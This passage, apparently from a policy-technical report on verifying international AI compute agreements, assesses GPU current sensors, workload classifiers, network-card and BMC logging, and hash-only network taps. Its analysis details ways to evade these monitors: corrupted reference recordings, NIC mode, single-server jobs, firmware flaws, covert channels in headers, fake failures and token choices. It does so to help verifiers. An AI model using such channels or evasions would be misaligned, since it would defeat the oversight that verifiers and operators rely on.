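Gargiulo and Kulp used only one GPU, and their inference recordings covered models reading text but not writing it. Reading is arguably harder to tell apart from training, because it keeps the chip busy in much the same way as training's forward pass. But a chatbot spends much of its time writing, so a coil in a real data center would pick up signals that the classifier wasn't trained on.

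The coil also has practical drawbacks. Somebody has to install one on every monitored GPU and make sure technicians don't move it, which probably means having the verifier's staff on site. But the recordings don't need to be as detailed as the ones in the study. Keeping only one sample in 256 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

Other physical signals may also prove useful. Rahman's next project is a test rig of six GPUs with a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a Rogowski coil, according to Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*. The listed sensor equipment, including a 3D printer, costs less than $2,000.

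### Comparing the current with declared work

A classifier that learns from examples of cheating may miss a new kind of cheating. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) avoids this by training a model only on permitted work. The operator declares what it will run, the verifier records the GPU's supply current during that work, and the monitor later flags anything that looks different.

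Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from a single H200 that was idling, training or doing inference. The declared work was idling and inference. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

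These are the best detection results so far, and three seconds is fast enough to catch even a very short experiment. But at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a data center with 100,000 chips would have to deal with about 270,000 a day. This estimate is based on a single false alarm, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

The weak point is the reference recording. If it leaves out a legitimate activity, false alarms soon alert the verifier. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was legitimately idle. A corrupt recording is much worse because it may cause no false alarms. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier makes the recording, the monitor treats training as normal and can then miss hidden training.

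A verifier therefore has to control the recording session closely, for instance by supplying the software itself and rerunning some of the work elsewhere. Kimpson tested one declared model, but a commercial data center may serve dozens and update them every few weeks, and each update could require a new recording. As the reference grows to cover more kinds of permitted work, an operator can also more easily find a way of training that resembles one of them. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the monitor in this way.

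*ShadowScope* (2025) uses a similar comparison to detect attacks on GPU programs, checking a program's counter readings, segment by segment, against a known-good run of the same program. The improved version gets its readings from custom counters, so a verifier could not simply switch it on in an existing data center.

### Puzzles for machines that the verifier doesn't trust

The puzzles that Monfared and colleagues send to a GPU are designed for a verifier who trusts neither the server nor the chip's firmware and has no sensor in the building. Each of the four kinds of puzzle occupies a different part of the chip.

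The memory puzzle is the most practical. The verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, 60 gigabytes in the tests on an H100. At unpredictable moments it asks for a calculation that needs that data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the answer takes longer. In the tests, the delay exceeded 350 milliseconds, which was easy to detect. A language model with 72 billion weights caused such a delay because it was too big to fit beside the data and pushed some of it out.

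This puzzle uses hardly any power and doesn't noticeably slow other work, but it fills 60 of the chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves too little for an operator to serve a large model to customers. The puzzle makes more sense for chips that the operator claims are idle. Even then, a small experiment might fit in the remaining 20 gigabytes, and agents run a lot of small experiments.

The other three puzzles use more computing power because they keep the chip's processing units busy. One requires searching for a number whose hash meets a target, another requires a long chain of calculations that must happen in order, and the last requires multiplying large matrices. The answers took longer to arrive when a language model was running on the same GPU, and larger models caused longer delays.

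Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for a late answer and did not measure how often the puzzles would give a wrong result, so a base-rate calculation isn't possible for the puzzles. Their tests also used models doing inference. A late answer is evidence that a chip is doing something else, but the verifier would need another source to find out what.

### Working out which model is running

If an agreement permits only listed models, the verifier must know which model is on the chip. Several research groups have recovered parts of this information from physical signals, mostly while taking the role of an attacker trying to steal it.

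In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimate a model's size from detailed counters of what the GPU did at each step of the calculation. The published code, sept-usc's *Wave*, searches for a model outside the claimed size that could have produced the same readings, and the claim fails if there is one. The tests ran on an H100 and two consumer GPUs, with claims 25% above or below the true size. In some tests, the operator of a larger model had tried to make it look smaller. Rahman and Tajdari give Wave's accuracy at identifying inference workloads as 87% to 93%.

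They also put its overhead at 1,200% to 5,300%, so a calculation that normally takes a minute would take 13 to 54 minutes. The slowdown comes from the software that reads the counters, a debugging tool that Nvidia did not design for continuous use. A data center could not run this way. Spot checks on a few tokens would be feasible, but an operator would almost certainly notice one and could switch to a permitted model until it ended.

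Reading magnetic signals doesn't slow the chip. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable reveals the structure of a neural network, such as the arrangement of its layers. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies from 2026 that did something similar with electromagnetic signals, including one at long range.

When two programs take turns on the same GPU, one can also estimate how long the other's turns last and work out from the pattern what kind of network the other is running. Memory readings are less informative with existing tools. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference* points out that Nvidia's built-in counters count all of a core's loads from memory together, whatever the address, so they don't show which part of the memory the model used.

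Most of these results concern a model's architecture, but checking compliance with an agreement usually requires information about its weights. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog by researchers in chip design, no existing side channel can reliably recover the weights of a model with billions of them. A developer can retrain a permitted model to be better at AI research without changing its architecture, and the current in the power cable would probably look much the same for both models. To tell them apart, a verifier would need a hash of the weights or would have to rerun some of the work and compare the answers.

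Operators may be relieved that a coil can't copy their weights, but they would also worry about exposing a frontier model's architecture, which is a trade secret too, because a rival government would own the coil. The verifier could offer to record at a lower rate, since detecting training doesn't require 10 million samples a second. Researchers would have to test whether a lower rate would also protect the architecture.

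### From one server to a whole site

Nearly all of these results come from laboratory tests on one GPU or one server, where the researcher knew what was running. There is less evidence from larger systems, and most of it comes from people who were trying to manage electricity, not catch anyone. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2023 study by Patel and colleagues, who found systematic differences between the power use of training and inference across Microsoft's Azure cloud. *Minos* (2026) groups workloads on computing clusters by their patterns of power use. On an AMD chip, a Llama model doing inference produced power spikes throughout its run, while a scientific simulation stayed near idle most of the time, with occasional large bursts. This suggests that such patterns are not limited to Nvidia's hardware, but nobody in these studies was trying to hide what they were running.

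A verifier who can't get into the building might have to use the electricity meter for the whole site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models the load behind such a meter as a sum:

P(t) = P_main(t) + Σ P_small(t) + Σ P_fine(t)

Here P_main is the power drawn by one dominant training run at time t, and the two sums are the total power drawn by smaller training runs and by fine-tuning runs, which adjust finished models. The aim is to tell whether the dominant workload is training or inference. The smaller runs make this harder because their power draw also fluctuates in the same range of frequencies.

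The agent's 12 jobs would be among the smaller runs. In this model, the same smaller runs are present whether or not the site is training a big model, so the method has to ignore them as noise. That is reasonable for finding a frontier training run, but the method doesn't make a building's meter any more useful for finding small experiments.

### Training is often permitted, and research is often inference

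A verifier with even a perfect classifier would learn only which chips were training and when. How useful that is depends heavily on the rule being checked.

| Rule | What a perfect classifier would contribute |
|---|---|
| Limit on the size of training runs | The number of chips that were training and for how long, which gives a rough upper limit on operations but doesn't show which jobs belonged to the same run |
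| Inference on permitted models only | Direct evidence of any training, but not proof that the model was on the list |
| Cap on capabilities research | A division between training and inference, when both can fall on either side of the cap |
| Ban on agents doing research of a named kind | Very little, unless the research involves training in a place where the operator declared none |

The classifier fits the inference-only rule best, because it separates the agent's 12 training jobs from its 400 model calls.

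Under the cap or the ban, the same output could be badly misleading. The agent does all its thinking, coding and planning in the 400 calls, which a classifier would label as inference, just as it would a customer's request for a recipe. Many of the agent's experiments might also be inference, because testing a new prompt, filtering a dataset or comparing two finished models doesn't need a backward pass. A verifier who treated training as a proxy for restricted research would miss all of that work, and would count a university's permitted training run against the limit.

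A better sensor wouldn't fix this, because of the semantic gap. Power and counter readings are more useful for testing what the operator has already claimed. If the scheduler's log lists job 55120 as customer service and the current shows five hours of training, the operator has a contradiction to explain. But if the log lists the job as an optimizer test that a human researcher designed, the current will be consistent with that entry even if an agent designed the test.

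## Logging on network cards and management controllers

The counters in Rahman and Tajdari's classifier normally reach a log through the server's operating system, so whoever controls that system can change them before they are logged. Two other computers in the same server can collect evidence without going through the operating system: the data processing unit (DPU) on its network connection and the baseboard management controller (BMC) that manages its hardware. Each has its own processor, memory and software, so both can keep logging if an agent or a hacker takes over the operating system.

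Large data centers already use management controllers and DPUs, which are network cards with their own processors, so a designer wouldn't have to invent new hardware. A DPU can also run fairly complex logging software. Nvidia says its BlueField-4, for example, has a 64-core processor that works independently of the server's.

### What a network card can record

A DPU sits between the server and the network. Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* explains that in the default mode of BlueField cards, network traffic must go through a switch that the card's own processor controls. The server has no network connection until that switch has loaded. A logger on the card could therefore be ready before the server's first connection, so an agent couldn't use the start-up period to send data unrecorded.

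Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar design called Nitro. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, separate cards carry all of a server's network and storage traffic, even when a customer rents the whole machine without a hypervisor. The main card also receives the commands that start and stop customers' machines, and AWS logs every command.

Traffic volumes are the easiest thing to record. Nvidia's *DOCA Telemetry Service Guide* describes a program for BlueField that takes a reading every second by default. It counts the bytes and packets through each port, and how often other machines read or wrote the server's memory directly. A DPU can also log which addresses the server contacted, when, and for how long. If the server keeps its files on networked storage, the card can log how much data it read and from which storage volume. This is useful for tracking AI research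 because a training job has to read its data and save its weights.

Logging the content of the traffic is much harder. BlueField-4 handles up to 800 gigabits a second, and a full copy at that rate would fill 360 terabytes of storage every hour. If administrators let the card's switching hardware forward packets without involving its processor, logging software on the card gets counts but no content. Many programs also encrypt what they send, so a copy would often be unreadable.

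AWS's Nitro cards encrypt the traffic between servers, so data reaches the card in readable form unless the customer's software has already encrypted it. In principle, AWS could log the data on the card. But AWS promises customers that its staff cannot get into their machines, and a log of everything those machines send would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

A program called Argus can also use the BlueField card to read the part of the server's memory where the operating system keeps its own records. According to Nvidia's *DOCA Argus Service Guide*, it can log running programs, a hash of each program file, open files, network connections and some typed commands. Nvidia built it to catch intruders, who can't easily switch it off because it doesn't run on the server.

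For the optimizer test, Argus might record that a program had opened train.py, which no traffic counter could show. The hashes would help less, because researchers usually write training code in Python, and the program file that runs is then the Python interpreter, not train.py. If the agent rewrote train.py 12 times, Argus would log the same hash 12 times.

Argus supports only servers with x86 processors, so it doesn't yet work on Nvidia's GB200 and Vera Rubin systems, which use Arm processors. Nvidia plans to add Arm support later. Argus also needs particular memory settings on the server, so anyone who controls the server could probably block it by changing them.

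### Traffic that never reaches the card

A DPU misses most of the data that moves during training. AI servers usually have a front-end network, which connects them to users and storage, and a separate back-end network, which connects accelerators in different servers. Nvidia says that cloud providers have used DPUs to manage the front end, while cards called SuperNICs handle the back end. In each compute tray of a Vera Rubin rack, the DPU's connection can carry 800 gigabits a second, and the SuperNICs' connections can together carry 6,400. Eight-ninths of the tray's network capacity therefore bypasses the DPU, not counting the NVLink connections between accelerators.

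Suppose the model in one of the agent's 12 training jobs has a billion weights. In five hours, 64 chips could train it on about 77 billion tokens, or roughly 150 gigabytes of data. The DPU in each of the eight servers would record about 19 gigabytes arriving from storage. With a million tokens per step, the job would take 77,000 steps, and at each step every server would send the others at least 2 gigabytes of updates if they were uncompressed. Over the whole job, each server would send more than 150 terabytes, about 8,000 times as much as its DPU recorded. If all 64 chips were in one Vera Rubin rack, the updates could travel entirely over NVLink and never reach any network card.

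Nvidia has started to close part of this gap with BlueField Astra, which it announced in January 2026. Astra lets the DPU in a Vera Rubin system configure and monitor the SuperNICs without involving the server. The DPU could then log how much data crossed the back-end network, but it couldn't copy all of that data, because the data would still go through the SuperNICs.

An operator could avoid the card even more simply by keeping each job inside one server, for example by using eight chips for 40 hours instead of 64 chips for five hours. The chips would exchange their updates inside the server, so the card would record only the data going in and the results coming out. If the training data was already on the server's own disks, a BlueField card might record hardly anything. Nitro handles this case better because it also puts a card between the server and its local disks.

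An operator can also turn a BlueField card into an ordinary network adapter by switching it to NIC mode. In this mode, a BlueField-3 card's operating system doesn't start, so no logging program can run on the card. If the card is in its default mode, the server's administrator can make the switch with one command and a restart. Nvidia recommends NIC mode for saving power and improving performance, so an operator would have a plausible excuse for disabling logging this way.

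### What the BMC can record

Programs communicate with a BMC through Redfish, a standard set of web requests. According to Cisco's guide to one current GPU server, the BMC keeps an inventory of the hardware, monitors its health, stores logs, controls how the server starts and gives administrators a remote console. The BMC usually has its own network port, so these functions don't depend on the server's main connection.

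Nvidia's list of possible readings for its DGX GB200 systems includes each accelerator's power, energy use and temperature, how busy its multiplication units are, and how much data it sends over NVLink. It also includes firmware versions, restarts and whether somebody has opened the server's case. Nvidia warns that the list can change with the hardware and firmware, so a verifier would need to check it again after updates.

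The NVLink readings partly make up for the DPU's biggest omission. They can't show what the chips sent one another, but they could show that a server was doing a lot of work internally while its network card carried little traffic.

BMC readings could also help classify workloads. They include close equivalents of most of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used, and they don't pass through the server's operating system. Somebody would have to test whether a BMC supplies the readings often enough for classification, and most of them would be unavailable in Nvidia's full confidential mode.

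Restarts and console sessions are worth logging because an operator could use them to hide work. A technician could start a server from a different operating system with no monitoring software, run a few experiments overnight and then restore the original. The original system's log would show only that the server had been off, but the management controller (BMC) could record two restarts, a change of startup disk, a remote console session and several hours of high power draw.

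A BMC can also collect attestations from other components using SPDM, a standard protocol. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists support in BlueField-3 cards, three generations of ConnectX network cards and the newest NVLink switch chip. A verifier could therefore check the firmware of the network equipment as well as the accelerators. The signatures don't cover the power and temperature readings, which is also true of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service.

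### The optimizer test in both logs

This invented example shows what a network card and a management controller might record about one training job. The agent is testing optimizer B in job 55120, which runs on eight servers with eight accelerators each.

| Time | DPU logs | BMC logs |
|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | The agent's server sends 6 kilobytes to the job scheduler | Nothing unusual |
| 14:00 | Eight servers start reading from a storage volume called "text-09" | Power rises from 2.1 to 8.2 kilowatts per server |
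| 14:01 to 18:59 | About 150 gigabytes arrive from storage, and one server saves an 8-gigabyte file every hour | Power stays near 8.2 kilowatts, multiplication units are 71% busy, NVLink traffic is heavy |
| 19:00 | The last 8-gigabyte file goes to storage | Power falls to 2.1 kilowatts |
| Whole period | No change of mode | No restarts, firmware changes or console sessions |

The size of the saved files is a faint clue about the optimizer. Many optimizers keep two extra numbers for every weight, and a job has to save them along with the weights to resume later. At 4 bytes per number, a model with a billion weights would need a 12-gigabyte file. An optimizer that kept only one extra number would need 8 gigabytes. An analyst who compared all 12 jobs might notice the two sizes and guess that somebody was comparing optimizers. But a smaller model would also produce a smaller file, and the operator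 could pad every file to the same length.

The DPU in the agent's own server would also record the agent's 400 connections to the inference gateway and 12 to the scheduler. The timing of these connections could help link the model calls to the training jobs, which the accelerators' readings can't do. This works best if the agent has a server to itself. If 200 agents share one, their connections are mixed, and the DPU's records may not show which agent made which call. Neither the DPU's records nor the management controller's can establish whether an agent or a person designed the experiment.

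### Who manages the two devices

Both devices run independently of the server's operating system, but the company that runs the data center normally controls them. BlueField has a "zero-trust" mode that stops the server's administrator from reading the card's counters or changing its firmware. The data center's administrators still control the card through its own processor or its BMC, and they can lift these restrictions with a single command.

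They can also decide what the card logs. Nvidia's telemetry program doesn't save readings to disk by default, and an administrator can stop it from starting by moving one file. Another setting makes the program report 0 instead of the usual -1 when it can't read a counter. This helps with monitoring tools that reject negative numbers, but it makes an unreadable counter look like an idle connection.

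Nitro gives the owner at least as much control. AWS writes and signs the firmware for its cards and can replace it while customers' work continues, with almost no visible effect. Customers have some protection from abuse through limits on staff access in AWS's contracts and a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group, both cited in AWS (2026). These are good reasons for a bank to rent Nitro servers, but they wouldn't reassure a Chinese verifier who suspected that the US government had told Amazon to install different firmware. The verifier would also have to get the records from AWS, since Nitro's components never start a connection, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*.

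These logs work best against a tenant or a rogue agent, which would have to break into the management network to erase them. A careful provider keeps that network separate. But a company that lets agents maintain its servers may give them the BMC passwords, and the separation would then offer little protection.

### Security flaws in BMCs

Even the protection against outsiders depends on sound firmware, and BMCs have a poor recent record. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in AMI's widely used BMC software that let attackers bypass the login remotely. On June 25, CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, announced evidence that attackers were using it. It was the first BMC flaw on the agency's list of exploited vulnerabilities, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* explains that such flaws are dangerous because a BMC has full access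 to the server and works outside the operating system's control.

heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that researchers also found ways to install altered firmware on BMCs from Supermicro, a large server maker, partly because an earlier fix was incomplete. In January 2026, Supermicro disclosed more weaknesses in its firmware checks, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Supermicro BMC safety instructions January 2026*. Two other serious flaws followed in June and July. The cloud provider CoreWeave found the June flaw, which could permanently compromise the controller, according to Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure*.

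An attacker needs administrator rights to use the June flaw. This requirement would reassure most customers but not a verifier, because under an agreement the people with administrator rights work for the operator being verified. A weakness in the firmware checks is worse for the verifier, because the operator could use it to install a BMC program that reports false readings and survives reinstallation of the operating system.

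These flaws could also give a guilty operator an excuse. If a verifier caught a BMC reporting 2 kilowatts while the electricity meter showed 8, the operator could blame hackers, and a known vulnerability in the firmware would make that claim hard to disprove. Sending readings out of the building every few minutes would help, because a later break-in couldn't change the ones already sent.

A verifier can't avoid the problem by freezing the firmware at a version it has inspected. Manufacturers and researchers announced at least five sets of serious BMC flaws between March 2025 and July 2026, and a frozen BMC would have stayed open to attack. Inspectors would have to approve new versions within days, several times a year, for every type of server in the data center.

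### Making the records useful against an owner

A verifier would need its own keys to check on the owner through these devices. According to Nvidia's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, a BlueField card currently signs its SPDM measurements with a certificate that chains to Nvidia, the only kind Nvidia supports. Anyone requesting the measurements also has to log in with the BMC's password. The verifier therefore depends on the chip's maker to identify the card and on the operator to grant access.

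During an inspection, the verifier could instead have each device generate a new secret key and register the matching public key. The device would then sign and number its log entries, like an accelerator with a sealed log. The verifier would also need a veto over firmware updates, because otherwise the operator could load firmware that signed false entries with the genuine key.

Operators would have fair objections to some of this. Anyone with an administrator's BMC password can restart servers, and Redfish can also set power limits, as Nvidia's *Redfish API* describes. Nobody should give a rival government that much control over a working data center. The verifier needs a signed copy of the log, and can get one without an administrator's login. The veto is harder to make acceptable, because a slow inspector could leave a dangerous security hole open for weeks.

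A veto is only useful if the verifier can tell what an update does. The firmware's source code would have to be open to inspectors, and the build would have to be reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. The verifier could then compile the code, hash the result and compare the hash with the device's attestation. Reading all the code would still be a big job, because BlueField runs its telemetry program in a container on top of an operating system. That is much larger than the checker Anderson had in mind, which would be small enough to test completely.

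The verifier also needs a trustworthy way to measure the firmware. A root of trust provides this. It is a small piece of hardware that checks the first code a device loads and signs a record of it. Nitro has a version of this, in which a security chip holds the BMC in reset until AWS's main card has checked the BMC's firmware. Amazon designed both parts, so a verifier would have to trust Amazon.

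Caliptra is a more promising candidate because its design is open. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it in 2022 as a root of trust that chip designers can build into their products for free. The specification, circuit design and firmware are public, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025). Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* reports that Google has been working with suppliers to put it in DPUs and BMCs as well as accelerators. The project released version 2.1 of the circuit design in October 2025, according to CHIPS Alliance (2025).

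Caliptra lacks the independence that an agreement between rivals would require. Its four founding companies, all American, make up the committee that decides major technical questions, and verifiers would probably want to inspect data centers belonging to two of them. A Chinese verifier would also have to check that the chip in a particular server matched the published design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

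Physical tampering could get around even a genuine Caliptra chip. A technician could attach a BMC's power sensor to the wrong cable, and approved firmware would sign the false readings. The verifier would need seals on the server's case or its own inspectors in the building to prevent that.

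## Recording traffic with taps on the network cables

A verifier that doesn't trust the operator's network cards could install its own recorder on the cables. In an AI data center, most cables longer than a few meters are optical fibers, which carry data as pulses of light. A network tap can copy this data with a splitter. The simplest splitter is two glass fibers fused together so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. The original signal continues to its destination, slightly dimmer, and the verifier's device turns the diverted light back into data.

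A splitter contains no electronics or software that could hide a trick, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. Its main drawback is that it dims the light, so engineers need to know how much light a link has to spare before they tap it, as Crook and Carpenter point out in *Monitoring 400Gb/s transceivers using EDGE™ TAP modules*, a paper from the cable maker Corning.

### From a request to a hash

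No operator would accept a tap that sent a rival government everything it copied. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a tap that sends only hashes. In the optimizer test, for example, the agent might run on an ordinary server and send call 212, a request to rewrite the update rule, to a model in a monitored group of servers.

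1. A gateway removes the encryption that protected the request on its way there.
2. A device called an active warden cleans the packets' headers, which hold addresses and similar information, and forwards the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. The verifier's hash processor hashes the contents of a batch of packets, perhaps 150 at a time, without interpreting them.
4. The hashes travel to the verifier on a separate fiber, and a splitter on that fiber gives the operator a copy.
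5. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that nothing else went to the verifier.
6. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which might state that certain hashes cover the request and answer in call 212.

The model's answer goes through the same equipment in the other direction.

The warden prevents software from hiding messages in packet headers. For example, the software that opens a connection can choose its port number. If port 5000 meant 0 and port 5001 meant 1, a thousand connections a second could carry about 10 megabytes a day that the hashes didn't cover. The warden replaces such numbers with random ones. If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

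The operator also worries that the hash processor could signal to the verifier by varying when it sends each hash, so it adds its own device to resend the hashes at regular intervals. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't changed the hashes. Neither side has to trust a chip the other supplied, which is a big advantage over logging in the accelerator, where a Chinese verifier would have to trust Nvidia.

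### Checking a random interval

The hashes are only useful if the verifier can later check what they stand for. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how. The verifier picks some hashes at random, perhaps months afterward, and the operator copies the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside the data center. These computers hash the data again, reassemble the packets into files and compare the files with the manifest. They then rerun the model on the recorded request to see whether it gives the recorded answer. Finally, an AI inspector or other software reads the text and judges whether the rules allowed it. If the data passes every check, that is all the verifier learns about it.

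The verifier doesn't have to check every record, because a few thousand random checks would probably expose even a small share of false ones.

The isolated computers form at least three small clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. All three must agree before a result leaves the room. Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which are too complicated for anyone to inspect fully. A small, simple computer therefore gives the fast chips the request, withholds the recorded answer and makes the comparison itself, so a dishonest chip can't just repeat the answer it was supposed to compute. (Cryptographic proofs of inference may eventually replace the rerun.)

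### Labels that the verifier can check

In the lower layers, the records that are hardest to falsify show little about what the activity is for. A tap eases this trade-off by separating recording from interpretation. Hashing bytes takes only a small circuit, so the recorder comes much closer than Linux or a DPU to meeting Anderson's condition that a checker be small enough to test completely. The operator stores the text itself but can't edit it unnoticed, because the verifier has the hashes. Complicated software can interpret the text later, and the verifier can re-examine old records when better software is available, so an operator who disguises something has to fool future inspectors as well as present ones.

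The manifest is the operator's description of its work, like a job name in a scheduler's log, but lying in it is much riskier. Suppose the operator labels call 212 as customer service when it was really a request to rewrite an optimizer's update rule. If the verifier happens to pick that interval, the isolated computers will find the request. The operator can't substitute a question about a late parcel afterward, because the hash wouldn't match. It also couldn't easily have sent the parcel question in the first place, because an ordinary model wouldn't have replied with optimizer code.

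A developer could train a model to treat questions about parcels as coded requests for research. The rerun would use the same model and produce the same answer, so it wouldn't expose the code. To prevent this, the agreement would also need some control over which models the operator may run.

The text also isn't always enough to tell who designed an experiment. An agent's requests often include its earlier steps and the output of its tools, which would be good evidence that the requests came from an agent. But a short request from an agent could be identical to one that a person typed.

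### Which cables to tap

An AI data center has several networks, which carry very different kinds of traffic. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates the cost of tapping each one.

| Network | What it would carry in the optimizer test | What a tap could record | Cost, as a share of the data center's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front end, to users and other systems | The agent's requests, the model's answers, the training code and the commands that start jobs | Everything | About 0.01% or less |
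| Storage | The training text and the saved weights | Hashes of everything | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Links between accelerators | Tensors, which are large blocks of numbers such as weight updates | Random samples | 0.2% to 1.5% for the optical links |

The front end is the best place to start because its traffic is readable and light. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs serving a chatbot sends out about 0.77 gigabits a second, which a cheap network card can handle. Most of that is labels, because a common format adds more than 200 characters of them to each token.

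But the tap's position matters a great deal for automated research. Cankaya and colleagues put theirs at the edge of the data center and focused on traffic with outside customers. If the agent, its model and its experiments were all in the same building, none of the 400 calls would have to cross the edge. The tap might record only a researcher's first instruction and the agent's final report.

To record the calls themselves, the verifier would have to put taps around smaller groups of servers. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests that a group serving a model could be as small as a few hundred accelerators. A data center with 200,000 GPUs would need almost 800 groups of 256. In the optimizer test, the calls would then cross a tap on their way to the model's group, and the training code would cross another on its way to the group that ran the jobs. The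 operator could still avoid the first tap by running the agent's program on the same servers as the model.

Links between accelerators are the hardest to tap, and their traffic is the hardest to read. There is too much traffic to store, so the tap would have to keep samples, or the operator would have to regenerate the exact numbers on request. Many of the links inside racks are also copper, which a glass splitter can't tap. Tapping them would require a device that reads the electrical signal and retransmits it, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year before anyone could manufacture one. In Google's data centers, a single pod can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a whole frontier training run could finish without its traffic crossing a tap between pods. The agent's jobs, at 64 chips each, could fit inside one rack.

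For automated research, front-end and storage taps are therefore better value than taps between accelerators. They would record an experiment's code, data and saved weights, and at least some of the conversation that led to it.

### Limiting bandwidth instead

A simpler approach is to measure or cap how much data crosses a cable, without inspecting the data. Large training runs stand out from inference because their servers constantly exchange updates.

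Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. Training sent an average of 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering questions with text used about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to causing a false alarm, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second, but stayed below the proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second.

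They also tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, a training method in which each server works alone for a long time before sharing its results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeded the limit, so an agreement would need an exception for that.

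The method is cheap, easy to explain and reveals few secrets. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran their monitor as software on the inspected servers, and they acknowledge an operator could trivially fake its readings. The verifier could instead meter the traffic with its own device on the cable. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also warn that reinforcement learning might fit under a limit because it consists largely of inference.

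A cap would do little to stop the optimizer test. If the eight servers could exchange only 1 megabyte a second, each 2-gigabyte update would take 33 minutes, and the 77,000 updates in one job would take nearly five years. But the operator could avoid the cap the same way it avoids a DPU, by running each job inside a single server, which takes 40 hours. Eight servers working this way would finish all 12 jobs in 80 hours, compared with 60 hours if they worked together without a cap.

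### Small results can get past the tap

The tap only works if data has no other way to leave. A technician could carry out a drive, or a server could send data by radio or through the building's power lines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the data center and which devices they touch, along with sensors for suspicious radio signals and sound. It also recommends jamming radio signals and filtering the power lines, and describes keeping hidden channels below a few kilobits a second as much more realistic than eliminating them.

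A leak of 1 kilobit a second would be too slow for smuggling out a large model, since a terabyte would take about 250 years. But research results can be far smaller. If the agent's 12 jobs tested 12 versions of an optimizer, the operator could report the winner in four bits.

Cankaya and colleagues consider an operator who sends secret messages out through the tapped cable by faking hardware failures and choosing the exact word at which each answer breaks off. About 96 genuine failures a day would be normal for 200,000 GPUs, and an operator who faked that many could send roughly 1 kilobit a day. The design also doesn't limit secret messages going in, so an operator could hide instructions for an experiment inside ordinary-looking prompts.

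This is a much more serious problem for a ban on automated research than for a limit on large training runs. Cankaya and colleagues accept that the tap can't prevent hidden computing whose results fit in a few bits, and that other checks have to catch it. One candidate is the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe, which looks for unexplained chip-hours. But the 12 jobs would use less than 0.1% of a day's computing on 200,000 chips, so the accounting would have to be extremely precise to detect them.

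### Encryption and rounding

Many data centers decrypt incoming traffic at a gateway, and the tap can go just behind it. If the internal traffic is encrypted too, the tap hashes the encrypted data, and the operator stores the keys so that the isolated computers can decrypt it later. This fails if the keys exist only inside a confidential computing system that even the operator can't open. An agreement would have to restrict that use of confidential computing, or at least require a way to recover the keys.

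Another problem is that a rerun may give a slightly different answer to the same question, even with the same model. A computer rounds its results as it adds numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. A GPU adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests it handles at once.

If the verifier tolerates small differences, the operator can hide messages in the model's answers by choosing between words that are almost equally likely. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could still carry about 0.1 bits per token, even with good statistical checks. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a stolen one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the operator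 controls all the answers.

MIRI's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce a GPU's rounding exactly. The operator would have to record the chip type, the model's weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips and the number of requests in each batch. The demonstration used a model with 4 billion weights, and the simulation was not built for speed, so somebody still has to show that the method is practical for a frontier model.

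### Stored secrets and false alarms

Because the verifier holds only hashes, the operator has to keep the original data for as long as the verifier may ask about it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100,000 GPUs would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, which would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of the data center, and packaging the tokens better would greatly reduce the storage needed. The legal problems may be harder to solve. For example, a company that has promised not to keep a hospital's questions can't produce them for an inspection a year later.

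The verifier could also guess what data was hashed if each hash covered too little data. A packet containing one token and otherwise predictable data has only about 200,000 possible values, so the verifier could try them all. Hashing 100 packets together makes guessing infeasible.

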